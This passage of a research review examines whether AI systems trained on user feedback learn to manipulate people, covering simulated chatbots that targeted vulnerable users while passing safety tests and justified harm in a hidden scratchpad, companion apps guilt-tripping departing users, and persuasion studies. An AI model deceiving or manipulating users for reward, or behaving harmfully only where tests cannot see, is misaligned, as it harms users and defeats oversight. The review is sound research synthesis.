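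Even models trained only on exploitable users often scored about the same on the tests as before. The model that had learned to target 2% of users in therapy-talk had scores indistinguishable from the original's. Adding safety data improved some scores without making that chatbot any less harmful. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, such as a lonely gambler asking for permission. The behaviour also carried over to new sub-environments and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained in action-advice also lied about bookings.

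One trained chatbot also wrote its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while explicitly planning to manipulate them. Its instructions heavily emphasised explaining its motives, and models' written reasoning does not always reflect what produces their answers. Still, the example suggests that a model could act on this incentive while claiming to care for the user.

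### What the simulation can't settle

The simulated users who rated these chatbots may have rewarded replies that real people would find absurd. Llama was rating Llama, which could have made the chatbot better at exploiting that model's quirks than people's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that in real life booking tools do not always fail and harmful choices do not reliably lead to good experiences. They wanted to show that the behaviour could emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how common it is.

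Williams and colleagues respond that their targeting result applies even if only a few real users reward harmful replies, as long as a model can recognise those users. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues, published around the same time, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Williams and colleagues regard that result as a conservative estimate because the people in the study had less personal information to give away than chatbot users do.

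The experiment does not clearly support the part of Russell's argument about long horizons. Horizons of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm than horizons of one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, which suggests that their method could not make use of the longer horizons, so the result is poor evidence that longer horizons are safe. But short horizons seem less protective for chatbots than for feeds, because nearly everything the chatbots learned to do was rewarded within a turn or two.

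### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Developers can also reward a model for winning over an audience that never talks to it, as Meta did when it trained AdLlama on clicks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

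For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought.

El and Zou compared the trained models with versions without that training on 1,024 new items per task. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 means the audience preferred the trained model's message 55% of the time.

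| Task | Model | Gain over an even split (points) | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
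| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful. Some of the false claims were small: one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

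The increases vary widely in size. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, an increase of about 32 false posts in 1,024. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14% in relative terms, which is only about three more pitches. The evidence for that rise is thin, because El and Zou ran the check three times and in two of the runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. In their abstract, they pair the 14% rise with a 6.3% increase in sales that came from the other training method.

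El and Zou also used a second simulated audience, which they described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, while average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

It is also unclear how much deception contributed to the gains. If invented details win over audiences, training on the winning messages will teach a model to invent more. But training could equally favour a livelier style that also contains more mistakes. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its success hardly did, while on social media Llama won more followers with less disinformation. Comparing the success of false and accurate messages in the same style would help show whether the falsehoods themselves contributed to the gains.

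El and Zou checked one result with people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more appealing to a real one. But participants saw only the pitches, so their choices could not reflect how the product turned out. El and Zou note that real users might know enough to penalise made-up claims.

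The simulated people don't change their preferences either. Each one reads two messages once and picks one, so the models can gain by appealing to the audience's existing tastes or misinforming it, but not by changing those tastes to earn more reward later. Most of the measured problems still became more common, even though the training was entirely myopic.

The researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI rejected the job because of its election content. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

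### When the audience changes the model

Users can also influence the model through their feedback. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained paired copies of three open models on synthetic political feedback based on real survey answers. One copy in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ.

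The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five training runs for each model, the differences on average matched the politics of the audience. Qwen's copies differed almost as often on subjects left out of training. But with gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. The researchers present the 90/10 audiences as a stress test, not an estimate of real audiences.

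Real audiences lean this way to some extent. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. Törnberg and colleagues combined the two findings in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Users chose models close to their own politics, the models adapted to the users they attracted, and the small initial differences grew under some conditions. When all the models learned from pooled feedback, the differences largely disappeared.

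This can happen without any users changing their minds. It is more like inflammatory posts driving moderate readers off a platform, because the system's behaviour changes who supplies the data. The simulated models move towards the average of the feedback they receive and are not rewarded for making their users more partisan, so the simulation does not test an incentive to shift preferences. That incentive requires a model's answers to depend on who rates it, and the simulation shows how strong that dependence can become.

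A single model could instead learn to tell each user what they want to hear. The researchers trained models on feedback from both parties and labelled every user as a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then gave the two groups different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen rarely did. The researchers ran this test only once per model. The results fit with Williams and colleagues' chatbot learning to agree with political users of every kind, but also suggest that models differ in how readily they learn this.

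### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps have the objective closest to a feed's, because a company can profit directly from longer conversations. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, interviewed Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School about his study of five popular apps, including Character.AI and Replika. When users said goodbye, the apps replied with an emotionally manipulative message nearly 40% of the time. Some messages made users feel guilty, and others suggested users were about to miss something. Users who received these messages stayed longer and wrote more, and fear of missing out worked better than guilt.

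This is evidence that deployed chatbots manipulate users and that the manipulation affects engagement, but nothing in the interview shows that the chatbots learned it from an engagement reward. A designer might have told the character to be clingy, or the model might have picked up the behaviour from fiction and online conversations, in which people often beg each other not to leave. A reward for longer sessions would favour such appeals, since each one can lengthen a session within minutes. To show that the reward had produced the appeals, a company would have to compare how often the same model made them before and after training on engagement.

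### Present, revealed and pursued in language models

The simulated settings were designed to include an incentive to exploit users. Whether a commercial assistant has this incentive depends on how heavily its training weights users' reactions relative to other reward signals, and outsiders cannot work this out without knowing those weights. The sycophantic update of April 2025 suggests that OpenAI's weighting created an incentive at least to flatter users.

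The simulations also show that ordinary training methods can *reveal* the incentive and that the resulting models *pursue* it. Williams and colleagues' chatbots showed this most clearly by treating users differently depending on whether manipulation would earn a better rating. They did this with a horizon of one or two turns and a model that is modest by current standards. This is stronger evidence of pursuit than researchers have obtained from any commercial feed, though it comes from artificial users.

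The narrower incentive in Russell's argument, to change what people want so that they yield more reward later, has much less support. Action-advice rewarded something like this, but over two turns and with simulated people whose choices the researchers had set up to earn reward. None of these studies followed real users long enough to find out whether a chatbot had changed their preferences. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical assistants, one with users' ratings and one without, and months later asking their users what they wanted and whether they were glad of any change.

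## How the length of planning changes the incentive

Russell's argument and the case for myopic training both assume that a long planning horizon gives a system a reason to change people and that a short one removes it. The simulated chatbots that learned to exploit their users within a turn or two are evidence against the second part of that assumption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general account of how horizon and influence are related, and concludes that changing the horizon cannot reliably remove every incentive to influence people. Carroll also led the 2022 recommender simulation, and Russell co-authored both papers.

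### When the person's reward function can change

The usual set-up in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition rule and one fixed reward function that scores every step. For a system that serves a person, using a fixed reward function means assuming that the person's judgements never change.

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. A person can therefore value the same action at −100 today and at 100 tomorrow, after their θ has changed.

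Designers still have to decide whose judgement counts. A feed trained with RL takes each click from users as they are at the time, so it maximises

*R*(*a*₁ | θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂ | θ₂) + …,

with one term for each step in the horizon. Here *R*(*a* | θ) is the reward that action *a* earns from a person in state θ. Nothing in this sum stops the system from choosing actions that move θ to wherever rewards are highest.

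Carroll and colleagues say a system has influenced someone if the person develops differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every strategy that maximises it influences the person. This is broader than a control incentive, because it also counts changes that are only side effects of the best strategy.

### How a feed gains by converting Bob

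In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His reward at each step depends on the state he is in when the step begins.

| Bob's current state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

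Over two steps, showing the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing them earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Showing the theories therefore earns more at any horizon longer than two steps, which fits the earlier break-even formula's result of 2.2 steps for a loss of 110 and a gain of 90. If the interaction never ends and the system discounts later rewards, showing them earns more once γ exceeds 0.55. Judged by the original Bob's preferences at all three steps, the plan that earns 100 is worth −300.

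A sceptic could say that the scores are wrong, because if Bob truly hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score it so low that no later pleasure could make up for it. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own score, and the two could keep responding to each other with more extreme scores forever. Adding their scores together also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both, which is hard to establish.

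The same numbers also describe a case in which many people would welcome the influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more. A horizon of two steps stops the trainer from helping Diana, just as it stops the system from converting Bob. Shortening the horizon removes influence whose rewards come late, whether or not that influence is good for the person.

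When the person gives a rating matters too. If Bob rates the system only after seeing what it showed him, the converted Bob gives the conspiracy theories 100, while the original Bob would have given inaction 10. Influencing Bob then scores higher than inaction at a horizon of 1. Users and annotators rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, so a reply can earn a better rating by changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues see flattery and hiding information from raters as examples of this effect. They also point out that the same training can look myopic if each step is a whole reply, but not if each step is a word fragment.

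### What changes as the horizon grows

Earlier researchers disagreed about how the planning horizon affects the incentive to influence users. Some recommended myopic systems, others gave examples of influence by systems that plan only one step ahead, and a YouTube researcher argued that longer horizons could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues explain how all of them could be right.

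A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes *N* steps, a system trained over fewer than *N* steps never completes the change during training. This applies to both teaching a difficult concept and slowly undermining someone's beliefs. A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to make up for the losses, as in Bob's case.

But a longer horizon can also lead a recommender to account for later harm that it would otherwise ignore. Suppose a misleading headline has a 50% chance of a click and an honest one 30%, but the misleading headline reduces trust and lowers the chance of a click on each of the next ten items by five percentage points. By choosing the misleading headline, a myopic recommender gains 0.2 clicks on average, while one that also counts the next ten items has a net loss of 0.3. According to Carroll and colleagues,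 YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests of them succeeded.

Chatbots have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that feedback on the next reply favours agreement and validation even when they lead to worse outcomes later. It cites a widely reported case in which an assistant kept giving a user a sense of progress and urgency for days while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. A longer horizon would discourage such behaviour only if the harm eventually lowered the reward. This user kept chatting, so a reward for engagement over several days would have favoured what the assistant did.

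These effects can combine so that influence yields more total reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and 9 in the third, and the reward then falls by one each step. Doing nothing gives 1 per step, and the system cannot change its first choice.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
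|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better choice at horizons of 6 to 15 and the worse one at shorter or longer horizons. A developer who saw this influence at a horizon of 10 could remove it by shortening the horizon to below 6 or lengthening it to above 15. But real systems can influence people in several ways at once, each with its own thresholds. A platform that lengthened its horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted.

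### When a long enough horizon guarantees an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under what they call weak conditions, a feed's usual objective always creates an incentive for influence if the planning horizon is long enough. The proof covers a world with a finite number of states, in which the outcome of each action is certain and the person has just two possible reward functions. The person's reward function changes only if the system takes a particular action, and it can never change back. The system must be able to reach that action, and its long-run average reward per step after the change must exceed what it could earn without the change by more than some positive amount, ε.

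Reaching and changing the person loses a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage grows by about ε with every further step. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then raises the average reward per step by 0.5, the system recovers the loss after about 2,000 steps. However small ε is, the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the last condition, that some achievable change would make the person more rewarding to serve. This is a factual claim about people, which the theorem assumes. Russell's supporters think it is usually true, because strong or predictable preferences yield more engagement. The theorem also sets no limit on how long "long enough" is, so the horizon it requires could be longer than any that a company uses.

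Real people can also change back. Bob does so whenever the system stops influencing him, so the theorem doesn't cover his case. Influencing him still earns the system more reward, because once converted he rewards the content that keeps him converted. If a user's new interest fades unless the system keeps giving up reward to maintain it, that loss could cancel the advantage. The theorem also concerns only the best possible strategy, so it shows when an incentive exists, not whether a system would discover it in training.

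### Short horizons that selection can undo

A system may not have the short horizon its developer chose for it. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with two "unit tests", problems simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers drawn at random from bell curves centred on zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time. Guessing just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. A learner that does this accepts a worse score now to make its future data more predictable.

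The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current move but reduces the reward on the next by 1. The researchers trained the learner with γ = 0, so it should always defect, and it passes the test if it does. If it cooperates, its training has somehow rewarded it for its effect on the future.

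Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At set intervals, copies of learners from the best-performing 20% replace the worst 20%, with slight changes to the settings that control how they learn. Each learner was still myopic, but selection compared results that depended on the learners' earlier actions. Learners in large populations often failed the tests. Failures were more common with more learners, because exceptional ones were more likely to appear, and with shorter intervals, because selection had more chances to take effect.

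Learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time scale cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is benefiting from the good situation it created. Selection then copies the learner because its reward is high.

Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that explicitly maximised reward over the interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The researchers also tested a Q-learner with γ = 0 and no outer loop, which mostly repeated its previous move. Its experience of cooperating therefore came largely from rounds after it had cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when given a particular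 starting memory and first state, but always learned to defect without them.

### The recommender simulation and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues next tested selection on a simulated news feed, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to test path-specific objectives. Each of 20 recommenders learned to predict users' clicks. Every ten steps, the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate. The researchers compared these recommenders with 20 trained without selection and repeated the experiment 20 times.

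Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. This extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy. At low accuracy, they caused less shift than equally accurate recommenders trained without selection. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

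That would support the argument that capability strengthens the incentive, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability here. Users are easier to predict once they have become more alike, so high accuracy may partly result from the shift. The effect also appeared reliably only when the mix of users changed faster than individual interests did. The simulation is therefore better evidence that selection favours changing the mix of users than that it favours changing individual users' interests.

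The researchers tried to counter the effect of selection with *context swapping*, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve its future situation moves on before it can benefit, so a rival benefits instead. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened at every step.

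Context swapping did not work in the simulated feed. It made no clear difference to the shift when selection was present, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this problem because each recommender changes its users differently, so the best recommendations for one group are no longer the best for another.

A platform could imitate context swapping by assigning each user to a different version of the feed every day. If one version changed users' preferences, the other versions would share the benefit. But each person would have used several versions, so the platform could no longer tell which one had brought them back, which is often what it wants to know.

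### Choosing versions by retention or ratings

Companies run an outer loop of this kind when they compare versions of a feed or chatbot in live tests and keep the one with the best retention. A seven-day retention test rewards any influence that brings people back within the week, whatever horizon the company used in training. The unit tests support the earlier point that comparing only a few versions selects weakly, since learners failed the tests mostly in large populations with frequent selection. Selection would be stronger if software generated and tested hundreds of versions automatically.

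Even a very short test could favour a model that influences users, for the same reason that learners cooperated when selection followed every step. If a company compares its current model with a new one on long-standing users, those users may already have adapted to the current model, which would give that model an advantage. Testing both models on new users would avoid this.

Selecting by thumbs-up ratings has a different effect, because users usually give them straight after a reply. The ratings reward pleasing people now and do little to reward changing what people will want later. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes candidate chatbots trained partly to attract "Love" reactions from users. The chatbots learned to use affectionate farewells, which attracted these reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when training gave the reactions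 moderate weight, and to 2.8% when it gave them more weight. The version trained with the higher weight sometimes said "bye" repeatedly.

A farewell can earn a reaction but may also end the conversation, so a model rewarded for longer sessions would have an incentive to keep the user talking instead, as companion apps do when users try to leave. The researchers limited the problem by training versions with different weights on the user signal and comparing them. Selecting among versions can therefore also work against exploitation, if the people choosing check for it and do not simply pick the highest-rated version.

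Companies can also lengthen the horizon without noticing, through the metric they have the system predict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender in 2016, which chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. That prediction depended on everything the user would watch afterwards, including the system's later recommendations. The system still looked myopic, because it made one prediction per video and picked the highest.

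In the first round of training, the system learns how long sessions last after each video under the old recommender. It then recommends the videos it predicts will lead to long sessions. Engineers retrain it on the new sessions, so its predictions now reflect what happens when it follows up on its own earlier choices. Each round evaluates the current strategy and then improves on it, which is a standard way of solving long-horizon RL problems. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds lead to the same strategy as RL over the full session. They suggest treating the longest period covered by any of a system's metrics as its real horizon.

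In practice, the predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. Nobody has established how much these factors weaken the effect. The argument also applies to chatbots. If a developer rewarded each reply according to a prediction of whether the user would return next week, training would appear to cover a single turn but would take a week of consequences into account.

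### Long tasks and long training horizons

The length of the tasks an AI agent can complete measures its capability, while the training horizon determines which consequences of an action count toward its reward. A model trained only on single replies might still carry out a long plan, because it learned from human writing how people plan. An agent trained on hundred-turn tasks might fail most of them.

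Recent methods for training agents use long horizons. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) contrasts them with training on reasoning problems, where the model writes one response and each step is a token, a fragment of text. An agent takes many turns, and its environment reacts to the complete response it gives in each turn. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives agents the same objective as a long-horizon recommender, which is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards from every turn.

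Often the only reward comes at the end of a task. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent completed the task. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes GRPO, a common method in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and receives one reward for each. Training then reinforces the actions in the attempts that did better than the others. If the negotiating agent from the earlier example invents a rival offer in its third turn and wins a discount in its fortieth, the reward for the discount also reinforces the lie.

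A reward at the end of an attempt also reinforces everything else the agent did in that attempt. *TRACE* (2026) explains that such a reward does not identify which turns made success more likely. If a lie helps only slightly, training may need many attempts to separate its effect from chance. Researchers are trying to solve this problem by estimating how much each turn contributed, which would help an agent learn useful steps faster, including lies that help it succeed.

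*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes another remedy, in which separate models or written rules score the intermediate steps. If those scores reflect whether a step was acceptable, and not just whether it helped, they could penalise the lie. But an agent that also receives the final reward, unlike one trained with MONA, still has an incentive to lie if the discount is worth more than the penalty.

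For influence over people, the number of turns matters less than whether anyone reacts before the reward arrives.

| What training rewards | Period the reward covers | Who can react in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | One reply | The rater, after reading it |
| Correct answers to reasoning problems | One response, often many tokens long | Nobody |
| Completed tasks using software tools | The whole task | Only people involved in the task |
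| Ratings of whole conversations | The whole conversation | The user, at every turn |

Russell's concern requires both a long horizon and a reward that depends on people's reactions, and the published methods discussed here mostly have one or the other. An agent that spends a hundred turns fixing a program has nobody to influence, and a chatbot trained on ratings of single replies has little time to gain from changing what a person wants. Training on whole conversations would combine the two conditions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes methods that compare multi-step segments instead of single turns, and lists extended dialogues among their uses.

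No published study appears to have shown that a language model's influence over people grows with its training horizon. The evidence that horizon matters comes from simulated recommenders and from small agents that learned to block a camera. Williams and colleagues ran the closest test in language models, comparing horizons of up to ten steps, but the results were inconclusive. Comparing one short horizon with one long one could also miss the effect. In the example where the system has an incentive to influence users only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, comparing 5 steps with 16 would show no incentive at either.

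## How persuasive language models are and what makes them more so

A system can gain by influencing people only if it is able to, whatever its horizon. In experiments, feeds have influenced people only weakly. One experiment on X, for example, found a two-point change in warmth towards the opposing party. If the argument from capability is right, a system that can converse should have far more influence, and researchers have now tested conversational persuasion on more than 100,000 people.

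### What a nine-minute conversation can change

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for a position the researchers had assigned it. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average model version shifted opinions by 9.4 points.

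Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation shifted opinions 41% more than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more with its GPT-4.5. This is the closest the study comes to comparing a chatbot with a feed, which can only show finished posts. But reading 200 words takes about one minute, compared with nine for a conversation. A feed could show several such posts in that time, although each additional post would probably have less effect.

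The study also separated the things that might make a model more persuasive.

| What differed | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o (two versions of the same size) | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
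| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness increases slowly with scale. On this trend, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest in the study would gain 3.2 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to Russell's argument because they test a system that selects its words for their effect on people. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each one would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The gain for commercial models was small, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for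 selection to matter. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

Personalisation never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers used. That counts against the idea that detailed inference about users would greatly increase a system's influence. But the models had only the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, rather than months of conversation. And the simulated chatbots that learned to target vulnerable users used personal information to decide whom to mislead, rather than how to argue.

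### Persuasion by volume of claims

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. Models that tried to reframe an issue in moral terms were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

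Of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, 81% were accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that fills a conversation with claims may just get more of them wrong. If so, training for persuasion can make a model less truthful even when lying earns no reward.

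### Against debaters and canvassers

A model that can produce facts instantly might be more persuasive than people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in typed conversations about ten British policies. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The shifts below are again relative to a control group.

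| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw how it would have responded at any stage of their earlier conversations. Their scores rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

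Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The lead therefore seems to come from how much information the AI can supply, not from a deeper understanding of the listener. A more capable model may not extend this lead much, since people can read only so fast.

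The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

The researchers then measured donations of real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p, more than three times as much. However, each participant had only £1 at stake, and the canvassers might have done better face to face.

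### Changing opinions and prompting action

The donation result does not show that the AI changed what people valued, since many participants may already have wanted to help children. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between changing people's views and getting them to act on those views. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, which required their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

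The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the models to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and gained signatures mainly among people who already did.

This matters for extrapolating from feeds to advanced AI because a system rewarded for users' actions can often get more reward by prompting people to act on their existing preferences than by changing them, much as Freitas-Groff argued about feeds. It also means that a ranking of models by how far they shift opinions may be a poor guide to which would get people to buy, donate or return.

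### Whether manipulation works better than argument

None of the results so far separates manipulation from honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures *efficacy* (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour) separately from *propensity* (how often the model uses manipulative tactics). These tactics include appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and casting doubt on a person's own judgement.

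The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. Others talked to the same model when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A third group read cards slanted towards one option. The table shows how many people switched sides, counting only those who initially opposed the view they were shown.

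| Subject | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where another language model checked Gemini's replies for manipulative tactics. It found them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The higher rate made no significant difference to whether people strengthened a belief, switched sides, agreed to sign a petition or agreed to donate. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while maligning opponents and casting doubt on other sources were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

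If argument works as well as manipulation, rewarding a model for persuasion gives it little reason to learn manipulation. In this study, argument worked as well for policy, but not for every subject. Across all three subjects, the instructions to manipulate produced significantly more change in three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health. Participants in the health study also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive without those instructions, so a livelier conversation could explain part of the difference.

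Participants believed their choices involved real money, but Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told them so afterwards. The model significantly increased financial commitments only in the investment study, where about 60% of those who talked to it staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing than others to commit themselves, even though the models strengthened their beliefs less. A test in one country or subject therefore doesn't reliably predict results in another.

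### How long the effects last

A recommender feed influences people for years, whereas most of these experiments measured the effect of a single conversation minutes after it ended. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in their views a month after talking to GPT-4o.

The study that compared AI with experts followed up with participants in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered again about policy, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but had not disappeared. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation study also received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect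 on how much they gave.

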